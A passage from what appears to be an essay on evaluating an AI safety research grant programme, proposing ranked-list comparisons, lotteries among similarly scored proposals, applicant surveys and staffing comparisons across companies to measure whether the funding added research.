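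Another comparison is possible because the new partners joined late. Under the original timetable, the institute would have made its decisions by about 19 November 2025, but OpenAI's grant came in February. If the institute kept a ranked list, it could identify the projects that £27 million covered but the first £15 million would not have. At the average grant, there would be about 27 of them. The institute could then check whether those projects had other offers of funding.

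In future rounds, a funder could do better still by drawing lots among proposals with similar scores. If there are 20 such proposals and money for 10, a draw doesn't lower expected quality, and it removes the worry that the committee knew something the scores didn't reflect.

A funder should also ask every applicant where else they have applied and what they will do if rejected. The Challenge Fund asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. Checking what happened to rejected applicants would show how often their research went ahead without the grant.

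To show whether researchers merely changed jobs, grant reports would have to record each recruit's previous employer and field, and whether that employer filled the vacancy. For professors with other projects, hours spent on safety would be a better measure than headcount.

Displacement is hardest to measure inside companies, because an evaluator would need them to disclose how many people and how much computing power they devote to safety. The evaluator could then compare the changes at Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI after they joined the pool with changes over the same period at Google, which is not a partner. Because there are so few companies and their budgets change quickly for other reasons, only a large cut would be detectable.
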